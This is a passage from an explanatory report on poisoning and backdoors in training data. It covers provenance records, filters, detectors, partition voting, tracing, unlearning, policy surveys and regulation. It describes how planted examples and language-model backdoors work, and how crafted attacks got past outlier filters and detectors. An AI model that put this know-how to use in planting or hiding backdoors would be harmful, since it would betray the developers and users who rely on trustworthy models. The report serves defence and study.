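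Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that does not need this knowledge. It fine-tunes separate copies of a base model on several different datasets from one teacher, and looks for a change in the weights that is nearly the same each time. In a simple case, it scores each direction of change by

score = mean ÷ variance

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 in another. Dividing the average change by its variance gives a score of 150 for the first direction and about 0.5 for the second. The second probably reflects skills that some tasks need more than others, while the first may be a hidden trait. The researchers then exaggerate the change in the first direction and see what the model starts to talk about. In a model of 7 billion parameters, they recovered the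 planted animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. They have not yet shown that the method works for a backdoor, and a customer who buys a single file doesn't have the varied datasets it needs.

For now, a buyer can judge the risk better by knowing which model generated the text than by inspecting the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generating model, or teacher, may work where inspecting its output fails. A developer that trains a model on text from an earlier version of the same model takes the largest risk, because the two share their starting weights. Using a teacher from another model family would reduce the risk and might add variety. But many companies fine-tune the same few open models, so a contractor's teacher and a customer's model could share a base without either company knowing.

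### What a provenance record contains

A buyer can trace the model that generated the data only if somebody recorded which one it was. The fields below, shown with invented entries, would be enough for most purposes.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset and version | Customer questions, version 4 |
| Supplier and original source | Supplier C, from its contract writers |
| Dates written and delivered | 1–30 April; 4 May |
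| Method | People wrote the questions; a model wrote the answers |
| Generating model | Name, version and base model |
| Changes since collection | Removed 310 duplicates; name of the person responsible |
| Licence | Commercial training allowed, no resale |
| Hash and signature | Code for the exact file, signed by Supplier C |

A digital signature is a code computed from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The NSA's guidance recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version.

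When a dataset arrives, the buyer would check the supplier's signature, recompute the hash, compare a sample of the data with its description, and look for missing fields. Under the guidance, the buyer should also sign the dataset at this point and should not store suspicious data. If staff later crop a picture or correct a sentence, they should save the result as a new entry and document the change. Before each training run, the buyer would check the certificate of the database that holds the data. If the check failed, the buyer would stop the run and audit the whole database.

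The history of changes needs protection too. An append-only log allows people to add entries but not to edit old ones. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. Altering entry 5 changes h₅ and therefore every later hash. An administrator who controlled the entire log could still recompute them all, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. The company may also have to erase personal data, so it can keep that data outside the log and record only that somebody deleted it.

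Existing standards cover different parts of this record. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a common list of fields in 2024, and work on it has since moved to OASIS, which develops open technical standards. A picture, video or other file can carry Content Credentials, which are signed information about who made it and how they edited it. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, and some versions can also list datasets. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists one of these, the CycloneDX machine-learning bill of materials, as a ready-made tool.

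| Record | What it covers | Main use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Trust Alliance fields | One dataset's source, history and permitted uses | Comparing suppliers before buying | The supplier fills in the fields, so the buyer must still check them |
| Content Credentials | One file and its edits | Tracing pictures and video | Many files have none, and software may remove them |
| Dataset entries in a bill of materials | The datasets behind one model | Finding which models used a bad dataset | Normally too broad to identify single examples |
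| Signed append-only log | Every recorded change, in order | Finding what changed, when and by whom | Nothing from before the log began |

These records complement each other. A small company could start with the list of fields and a hash for each delivery, which require little more than a spreadsheet and consistent upkeep.

Even basic fields are often missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, over 70 per cent of licences were missing, and over half of those given were wrong. A wrong licence is a legal problem, not evidence of tampering, but errors this common give a buyer reason to doubt the other fields too.

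### One compromised supplier out of three

Suppose a company builds a dataset of one million examples, with 500,000 from supplier A, 300,000 from B and 200,000 from C. The company trains five models on successive versions of it. In July, C reports that an intruder had been able to alter its deliveries between 3 and 17 May.

With full records, the company finds that C delivered 24,000 examples in those two weeks, of which 20,000 remained after cleaning. It removes these 20,000, or 2 per cent of the dataset. Two of the five models date from before 3 May, so the company needs to investigate only three. The log also shows that staff had a model rewrite some of C's examples for a separate project, which trained a sixth model. Without that entry, the company would probably have overlooked the sixth model, because the project's files don't mention C.

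Suppose the company kept only the merged file, with no column for the supplier. It can ask C for copies of the 24,000 examples and search for them, but cleaning changed the punctuation in many. If exact matching finds 60 per cent of the 20,000 that remained, 8,000 stay in the dataset, far more than the few hundred that can be enough for a backdoor. Looser matching would find more, but it would also pick up some legitimate examples from A and B.

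The amount of data at risk depends mainly on what the company kept. At an assumed €2 to replace each example, the costs would be:

| What the company kept | Examples it must discard | Cost of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier and delivery date for each example | 20,000 | €40,000 |
| The three suppliers' original files, without delivery dates | 200,000 | €400,000 |
| Only the merged file | 1,000,000 | €2,000,000 |

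Merging needs particular care with duplicates. If A and C supplied the same sentence and the software kept one copy, the record should name both suppliers. Otherwise the company might discard a sentence that it also has from A, or fail to notice that A had copied material from C.

The records did not prevent any of the tampering. C's systems signed every delivery in May as usual, and every signature was valid. A valid signature can't show that the right person used the key or, like a matching hash, that the contents were trustworthy. The NSA's guidance also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material. C could have given that assurance in good faith in May because it did not yet know about the intruder.

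Strict record-keeping also reduces variety somewhat. If checking a new supplier costs €5,000, the check adds half a cent per example for a supplier of a million examples, but €5 per example for a supplier of a thousand. A buyer that requires full records from everyone will therefore tend to buy from large firms. It may lose a volunteer group's recordings of a minority language, or a retired engineer's notes on old machinery, which are the kinds of material large suppliers are least likely to have.

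The buyer can reduce this loss by creating its own record. It can note who handed over the files and when, hash and sign them on arrival, and mark their earlier history as unknown. The files are then as well protected against later changes as the buyer's other data, and the buyer can find and remove them if a problem emerges. To find problems introduced before delivery, it has to read the material, which is at least feasible with a thousand examples.

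## Filtering before training and repair afterwards

Staff can read a thousand examples but not a million, so organisations use software to decide which examples to discard before training. The main filters remove examples that repeat others, score badly for quality, look unlike the rest, or make a trusted model worse. These filters can miss planted text that has none of these faults, and may discard legitimate text from an unusual source because it has several. If a model has been trained on planted text, deleting that text from the dataset doesn't undo its effect on the model, so the organisation also has to repair the model.

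### Removing duplicates

Software can find exact copies by hashing every document and keeping one from each group with the same hash. To find near-copies, it splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two pages contain 100 different runs between them and share 90, their similarity is 0.9. A developer with a cut-off of 0.8 would keep only one of the pages.

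Removing duplicate pages catches an attacker who posts the same page on hundreds of sites, but not one who rewords it each time. It discards little honest information, but it can change the balance between true and false claims. Suppose a dataset has 200 honest pages about a medicine, all copies of ten originals, and 20 false pages, each worded differently. The false pages make up 9 per cent of the pages on the subject. After the developer removes duplicates, ten honest pages and 20 false ones remain, so the false share rises to 67 per cent.

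### Quality scores and word lists

To build a quality filter, a developer usually picks texts it considers good, such as encyclopedia articles, and trains a small classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page, and the developer discards those below a cut-off.

Such filters remove most meaningless text, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that FineWeb's filter hardly distinguished carefully written attacks from clean text. A fluent page with a false claim or a hidden cue can score well because the filter measures style rather than truth.

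Filters are more likely to discard honest writing when its style differs from the reference texts. An early example is C4, whose makers discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms, even if the word was used harmlessly. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues used an automatic classifier to estimate each page's dialect. They found that the list had removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White American English.

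Newer datasets such as FineWeb-Edu rely on scores from a trained classifier, which can have a similar effect for another reason. If the reference texts contain almost no dialect, the classifier may give pages low scores simply for using it. A developer can check for this before filtering by comparing the share of pages the filter would remove from each language, dialect and type of source.

### Removing outliers

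An outlier is an example that differs greatly from most of the others. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five ways to find outliers, all with the same basic procedure:

1. Convert each example into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears.
2. Use the whole dataset to work out what a normal example looks like.
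3. Score each example by its distance from normal.
4. Discard the highest-scoring share of each class, for example 5 per cent, and train on the rest.

| Basis of the score | Examples the filter discards |
|---|---|
| Class average | Those far from the average of their class |
| Line between the classes | Those far from their class average in the direction that separates the two classes |
| Training error | Those that a first model, trained on everything, fits badly |
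| Common patterns | Those that a combination of the dataset's main patterns can't reproduce |
| Neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

These filters catch crude tampering, such as emails stuffed with tens of thousands of words. They also discard a fixed share of the data whether or not anyone has tampered with it. In a set of a million examples, a 5 per cent cut removes 50,000. If 5,000 of the examples are in a rare dialect, the filter could discard all of them, and they would make up only a tenth of what it removed.

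Filters can also remove valid data about new events. The first reports of a new kind of fraud are few, and a model trained on older cases fits them badly, so a filter based on training error may remove the examples a bank most needs. One remedy is to look for outliers separately within each language, region or type of customer. However, an attacker needs fewer planted examples to shift the average of a small group than that of the whole set.

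### Testing a batch on a trusted model

A company can also test a whole batch of data by training one model with the batch and one without it, then rejecting the batch if it lowers accuracy by more than a set limit. Nelson and colleagues' spam defence tested single messages in this way.

This test catches tampering that damages overall accuracy, such as many false labels, but it can't reliably distinguish small effects from chance. If the two models disagree on 40 of 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically moves the difference between their scores by about √40, or six cases, which is 0.6 percentage points. A limit much tighter than that would reject many harmless batches. An attack that affected two or three cases would therefore pass, as would most backdoors.

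Untampered data is most at risk of being wrongly rejected when it contradicts the old tests. If doctors changed the recommended dose of a medicine in June, a model trained on a batch with the new dose will fail a test written in May. The company has to update its tests before it can judge such a batch fairly, and the checking takes time, so the training data becomes less fresh.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

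Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past the outlier filters protecting linear classifiers, simple models that add up a weight for each feature of an example. Even with the filters in use, planted examples equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 per cent. None of the earlier attacks that the team tried got past the same filters, so a company that had tested its filters only on those attacks would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

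The new attacks succeeded because a filter based on neighbours accepts an unusual example if enough similar ones are nearby, and an attacker can plant those too. The filter requires five close neighbours, so it would reject three genuine recordings in a rare dialect while keeping a large enough group of planted examples. Removing near-duplicates first would probably stop the crudest attacks of this kind.

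Filters based on class averages are harder to mislead this way, because a few planted examples barely move an average. To get past these filters, the researchers searched for the most harmful examples that the filters would still accept. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the weakness of common filters to their shared assumption that planted examples lie far from clean ones.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the training method and the test cases. Few real attackers know all this, so the error rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Linear classifiers are also much simpler than language models, but *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) found that two later detectors for neural networks failed in a similar way on newer attacks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is precision, the share of flagged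 examples that were planted, and the second is recall, the share of planted examples that the detector found.

| Attack | Spectral Signature, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal response to each example | Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely cue and searches the data for it |
|---|---|---|
| A coloured square added to small pictures | 95% / 92% | 99% / 97% |
| Ordinary glasses worn in photographs of faces | 43% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
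| Altered features in a malware dataset | 2% / 15% | 0% / 0% |

Both detectors did well on the simple attack. But on the malware dataset, Spectral Signature would find about 150 of every 1,000 planted examples and wrongly flag about 7,000 clean ones. A security company that deleted everything the detector flagged would lose a lot of good data and still keep most of the planted examples.

A filter's test score is an average over the attacks its testers chose. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of planted examples in each of five known attacks but only 5 per cent in a sixth, for an average of 83 per cent. An attacker who knows the filter will use the sixth attack, and the filter will then catch only 5 per cent. A company can get a more realistic figure by asking a separate team to study the filter and try to beat it. Keeping the filter's cut-offs private makes an attack harder, though a user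 who can submit data repeatedly may be able to infer them.

Simple filters are still worth running because they take little effort and stop careless attackers. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends monitoring training data for statistical anomalies and checking for behaviour that appears only with particular inputs. The company should also protect the filtered data because, as Shan and colleagues point out, an intruder can plant examples between filtering and training. Hashing the dataset immediately after filtering and checking the hash before training would reveal this.

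### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Filters try to recognise planted examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead limit how much any example can do, on the same principle as the vote among models from different months. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each example's content, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
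3. Put each question to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The number of added or removed examples that the answer is certain to withstand is

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

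Suppose a bank trains 50 models, each on a separate part of its data, and 34 classify a payment as fraud while 16 classify it as honest. An attacker who plants eight examples can affect at most eight parts. In the worst case, eight models switch to "honest", and the result is still "fraud" by 26 votes to 24. A ninth planted example could produce a 25–25 tie, so if the bank treats ties as honest, the guarantee covers only eight planted examples.

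The guarantee of eight assumes that each change affects only one part, which is true when an attacker adds or removes an example. Altering an example can affect two parts, because the new content may move it to a different part, so the vote is guaranteed to withstand only four alterations. The bank could restore the guarantee to eight by assigning payments to parts using a record number that outsiders can't change.

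The guarantee does not depend on what the planted examples contain, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors too. But each model trains on much less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The last column gives the number of added or removed pictures at which half of the test answers were still correct and guaranteed.

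| Parts | Pictures per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | Fewer than half of answers correct |

Splitting the data into more parts should allow a stronger guarantee, but here the models became so inaccurate that their votes were too divided to provide one. The problem is much smaller on an easier task. When 60,000 handwritten digits were split into 1,200 parts, each model trained on only 50 digits, yet the vote was 95.9 per cent accurate and withstood 448 changes.

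Splitting the data among models also lowers accuracy much less if a company trusts its pictures and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the pictures and use only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 1,000 such models was 89.0 per cent accurate and withstood 392 changed labels. This would suit a shop that takes its own product photographs but pays strangers to label them.

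Splitting also makes rare cases harder to learn. If a type of fraud appears 20 times in the data, random assignment to 50 parts will put examples of it in about 17 of them. The models trained on the other 33 or so parts will have had no examples of it, and they may outvote the rest.

Later work has improved the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which uses each example to train several models and gives stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible protection if they use the most data-efficient models. That result depends on an unproven conjecture, but if the conjecture is true, a better voting scheme can't recover most of the lost accuracy.

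This method looks unpromising for large language models. To withstand 250 planted documents, the leading answer needs a lead of about 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. Dividing 15 trillion tokens among 500 models gives each 30 billion, enough for a model of about 1.5 billion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Running all 500 would take about as much computing as running one model of 750 billion parameters, but each would have only the abilities of a small model.

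Voting on free text is also difficult, because two good answers to a question may not share a sentence, whereas a payment is either fraud or not. The models could vote on one token at a time, but their votes would often split among several reasonable continuations, which would weaken the guarantee. Starting all 500 models from one large pretrained model would improve their answers, but tampering with that model could affect every vote.

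### Tracing a fault to its data

When a model makes a suspicious mistake, an investigator wants to know which training examples caused it. Removing each example in turn and retraining would take far too long, and it might not work, because planted examples usually have an effect only as a group. Shan and colleagues search for the whole group instead. Their tool needs the model, all its training data, and the exact input that produced the mistake:

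1. Estimate how each training example affected the model's weights, and sort the examples into two clusters with different effects.
2. Adjust a copy of the model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on one of the clusters.
3. Give the copy the suspicious input again. If it makes the same mistake with at least as much confidence, set the cluster aside as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more innocent clusters can be found.

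In one test, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of about 91 per cent. This rose to about 98 per cent without an innocent cluster and fell to about 0.1 per cent without the planted cluster. The difference is large enough to make the third step reliable.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering pictures and malware, the tool's precision was at least 98.4 per cent and its recall at least 96.8 per cent. In a typical case with 5,000 planted pictures among 50,000, it would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. The planted examples it missed may not matter much. When the team left such examples out of one attack, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.08 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent when it left out the same number of planted examples at random.

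The search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The longest search covered 2.6 million photographs of faces, and using five machines cut it to about 50 minutes. An older method that estimates the influence of each example separately was still running after 15 days on 1.3 million pictures.

Attackers who tried to confuse the tool mostly weakened their own attacks. In one trial, they added 10,000 examples designed to blur the boundary between planted and clean data. The tool's precision fell from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8 to 21 per cent.

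With good provenance records, a company can link the traced examples to the supplier or account that provided them. Identifying the source is also a problem in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for tracing a fault to the participants who caused it. They found that defences applied during training often worked poorly when participants' data differed greatly, so variety makes prevention harder in this setting too.

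Tracing can begin only after somebody has noticed a mistake and kept the input that caused it. It also finds only the data behind that mistake, so a second backdoor would stay hidden. Shan and colleagues tested classifiers trained on at most a few million examples, and their results don't show that the method would work on a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Retraining without the planted data

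The surest repair is to delete the planted examples and retrain from scratch. This removes their influence completely, but only if the company has found all of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments in which 1 per cent of the training data was manipulated. Retraining did not remove the harm even when the researchers deleted 80 per cent of the manipulated examples.

This is expected if an attack needs a fixed number of documents, since the fifth that remains may be enough. The company would then pay for a complete training run and end up with the same backdoor.

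### Unlearning

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. Researchers developed it mainly so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data without retraining. It could also quickly repair a model trained on tampered data, but the evidence so far is mostly disappointing.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Each method was given every planted example and up to 10 per cent of the computing used in the original training. None matched retraining across the different attacks.

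The methods did best against attacks that lower overall accuracy. With 1,250 planted pictures in the CIFAR-10 data, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6 per cent. Continuing to train on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for retraining. But the same method usually failed against targeted attacks, even though the model's overall accuracy looked good. Two other methods, which push the weights away from the planted examples, left the classifier no better than chance in the accuracy tests.

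Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Planted examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. The direction also matters. If v is the change needed to remove the tampering and c is the change that clean data produces, then progress depends on

v · c = |v| × |c| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. When the two changes are nearly at right angles, cos θ is close to zero, and more clean training does almost nothing to the tampering.

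This may explain why Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor so quickly with a hundred examples of German questions with English answers. Those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, whereas general clean data may be unrelated to it.

It is also hard to check whether unlearning worked. Most of the eight methods did well on a common audit, which tests whether the model still fits the deleted examples unusually well. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter test. Before training, they added random noise to some examples and recorded it. After unlearning, they measured whether the model's sensitivity to changes in those examples still matched the noise. For a model that never trained on the noisy copies, the match should average zero. They found that traces remained. A company could add harmless markers of this kind to its own data to check its deletion methods.

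*MUBox* (2025) found that the success of repair varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 falsely labelled pictures but not when removing 5,000. Attackers can also target the repair itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes planted data that makes some unlearning methods much slower. A user can raise a company's computing costs by submitting such data and then asking for its deletion.

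Unlearning may have an advantage over retraining when the company has found only some of the planted data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers removed a simple backdoor after identifying just 10 per cent of the manipulated data. Their method weakens the parts of the model most closely associated with the known examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined this method in *Potion* and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. Egan and colleagues' search for hidden traits in the weights needs no list of planted examples, but it remains unproven against backdoors.

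### Comparing the cost and delay of repairs

Suppose a company's full training run costs €1 million and takes 30 days, and both are proportional to the computing used. The table compares three repairs, assuming the company has already traced the planted data.

| Repair | Cost | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everything except the planted data | €1,000,000 | 30 days | Fails if enough planted examples remain |
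| Unlearn, using 10 per cent of the original computing | €100,000 | 3 days | Often leaves some of the tampering |
| Retrain 8 of 50 models in a voting system | €160,000 | 5 days | Possible only if the company split its data from the start |

If the company has a clean earlier version of the model, rolling back to it can protect users during the repair. Otherwise, if retraining takes a month, the company may have to suspend the service for that time or keep running a model it knows is faulty.

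Unlearning can be worth trying first even if it usually fails. If it succeeds with probability q and costs a tenth of retraining, which costs R, the expected cost of trying it and retraining after a failure is

0.1R + (1 − q)R

This is less than R whenever q is above 10 per cent. At q = 50 per cent, the company would expect to spend €600,000 and 18 days instead of €1 million and 30 days.

The calculation is valid only if the company can tell whether unlearning worked. If a bank has found the trigger for a backdoor, it can use it to test the repaired model. But if it knows only that an intruder had access to a supplier's files, it has nothing specific to test, so it has a stronger reason to discard all the data from that period and retrain.

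## How organisations set policy on sources, freshness and trust

A company that discovers tampering after training has to pay for a full retraining run or try a cheaper repair that often fails. The severity of the problem depends largely on decisions the company made months earlier, when it accepted the data. Without a written policy, engineers make these decisions one dataset at a time, often shortly before a release.

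### What a policy has to decide

A usable policy answers six questions:

- Which sources may the company train on?
- How does it verify the data from each source?
- How old must data be before training, and how old may it be?
- How much influence may one source, supplier or account have?
- Who can approve an exception, and how long does it last?
- What triggers a rollback, and who can order it?

Data needs both a minimum age (the hold period) and a maximum age, which excludes records that no longer resemble the inputs the model will receive.

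A simple measure of influence is a source's share of the total training weight:

share of source i = (wᵢ × nᵢ) / (sum of w × n over all sources)

Here n is the number of examples from a source and w is the weight that training gives each one. Capping this share limits how far a careless supplier can lower the model's overall accuracy. The cap is much weaker against a backdoor, because a few hundred examples can be enough to plant one, however small their share. A policy therefore also needs to limit the number of examples from any one party.

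Writing separate rules for every source takes too long, so a company can sort its sources into tiers. It trusts all the sources in a tier to the same degree and handles them by the same rules. These tiers differ from the usual security classification, such as the one the NSA advises in its guidance, which sorts data by sensitivity and mainly protects secrets. Payment records are highly confidential even though criminals create some of them, and a government's list of sanctioned companies is fairly trustworthy even though it is public. Each dataset therefore needs one label for secrecy and another for trust.

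### What surveys show about practice

The best-known early evidence comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), for which a Microsoft team interviewed a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack. The interviewers thought Tay's fame might explain this. But only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem, and 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer lacked the right tools. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

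These interviews are now dated, and most of the organisations worked in fields such as security, health and finance. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey of 271 people who worked with AI, mostly in Europe and North America. Nearly 72 per cent said outsiders had no access to their training data. Of these respondents, 47 per cent used no public data, but about 42 per cent took at least 1 per cent of their data from public sources, and 10 per cent took more than three-quarters. Outsiders could alter this public data before the companies collected it, even without access to the companies' own databases.

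Grosse and colleagues also found that most research on poisoning assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the data, which they rarely found in practice. In 2023 this suggested that researchers exaggerated the danger. The later fixed-count experiments weaken that argument, since a company that takes 1 per cent of its million training examples from public sources still accepts 10,000 public examples.

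*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) is the strongest recent survey for a payments company. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it collected answers from 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them and 130 regulators.

| Concern | Financial firms | Regulators | AI vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 50% | 57% | 35% |
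| Cyber and operational resilience | 46% | 59% | 32% |

Participation was voluntary, and "attacks on AI systems" covers much more than tampering with training data. The gap still matters to any firm that relies on a vendor to check its data, because the vendor may care less about the problem than the firm does.

Organisations don't always act on their concerns. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, questioned British organisations between August and December 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, about a third of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24 per cent of those businesses had practices to manage the security risks. That figure would probably be higher if it excluded businesses that were only considering AI.

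These surveys show that many firms worry about attacks and that fewer have prepared for them. None of the surveys covered how long organisations hold data, how much weight they give to each source or who approves exceptions.

One much-repeated figure needs caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports a poll of 3,000 IT security leaders in which 26 per cent said their organisations had suffered such an attack. That would be about 780 organisations, but few cases are publicly documented. The poll came from IO, a security and compliance company, and relied on what respondents believed had happened. Skilled tampering is hard to notice, so some victims may have answered no, while other respondents may have counted any bad data as an attack.

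### What AI developers disclose

A company that builds on another developer's model also depends on that developer's data policy. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48 per cent of respondents fine-tuned third-party models. Such a company's knowledge of the model's training data depends largely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, then its flagship model, and that Google released its documents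 for Gemini 2.5 late.

None of the index's 100 points covers how the developer protects training data from tampering. Twenty concern data, including its sources, how the developer processes it, and how users learn that their conversations may become training data. Another covers measures against theft of the model's weights. A developer might mention a filter for planted text under data processing, but it could score full marks without saying whether it has one.

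Developers may do more than they publish, and they can reasonably keep some details of their filters secret. But a developer could state how long it holds web pages, or whether it limits the ratings it accepts from one account, without telling an attacker much.

This silence affects companies further down the supply chain, where each can assume that the one before it did the checking. In the 15 industry interviews behind *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some participants said they could not assure their own clients that their AI systems were secure, because their vendors gave them no such assurance. Siva Kumar and colleagues had found similar reliance on vendors five years earlier, when a customer of an online machine-learning service said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

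### The joint guidance of May 2025

The most detailed official advice on this subject is guidance that the NSA wrote with the US agencies CISA and the FBI and with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It has no legal force and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, especially government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

The guidance tells organisations to use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible". It also tells them to retrain regularly on the latest data, to make the data representative of the whole subject, and to add more harmless data as a defence against planted examples. A bank can't do all of this at once. Frauds that investigators have confirmed are its most authoritative records, but they are few and arrive weeks late, and nobody has checked yesterday's payments, which are its newest and most representative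 records. The phrase "to the extent possible" leaves the bank to decide how much freshness to give up.

The experiments with 250 planted documents showed that a company shouldn't rely on adding data to protect against backdoors. Five months earlier, the guidance had advised adding data because extra examples can "outnumber" planted ones, provided that the planted ones are few.

The general advice favours authoritative sources, but the part on crawled web pages calls choosing trusted domains "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommends agreement among many sites instead. Either test can make sense, depending on the subject. A tax authority's website is the best source for a tax rate, but no official body publishes captions for photographs of dogs, so agreement among sites is the more useful test there. A policy has to specify which test applies to which subject.

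The guidance advises organisations without the resources to vet crawled data not to use it until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust. This would rule out scraping for many small companies, but it may only move the risk, because a small company that stops scraping will probably fine-tune a model that somebody else trained on the web. The guidance therefore also advises caution with any model whose developer can't certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. Developers publish so little about their data that a company following both recommendations strictly might struggle to find a language model it could use.

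The agencies admit that filtering at web scale is still being researched and that they can't prescribe exact methods. They suggest that suppliers provide test results for their filters. A buyer could ask for these results in a contract today, even without agreed methods.

### Laws and standards

Several laws and standards cover training data, but some require only documentation, and most of those that address tampering are voluntary.

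| Text | Status in October 2026 | Does it address tampering? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not by name | Sound data management, including records of where data came from |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | Yes | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning |
| EU summary of training content | Binding for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | No | A public description of the data |
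| China's standard for generative AI | In effect since November 2025; formally voluntary | Not directly | Checks of each source for illegal or harmful content |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Current edition from 2025; voluntary | Yes | Nothing; it classifies attacks and defences |
| UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Both published; voluntary | Yes | Security measures and records of public data |

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Careful records of where the data came from would help a company trace tampering, but the article deals mainly with quality and bias.

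Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data or any pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect its later inputs. The article sets no hold period, no limit on a source's influence and no test that a filter must pass.

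These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many payments companies will not have these duties even then, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A company could therefore be legally required to make its credit model resistant to tampering but not, under this article, its fraud detector, which is exposed to criminals every day.

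The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. Under the Commission's template, they list the largest tenth of the web domains they crawled, measured by amount of content. Customers can learn from this roughly what a model was trained on, but not when the developer copied each page or whether anyone checked it. A few hundred planted pages could easily come from the nine-tenths of domains that aren't listed.

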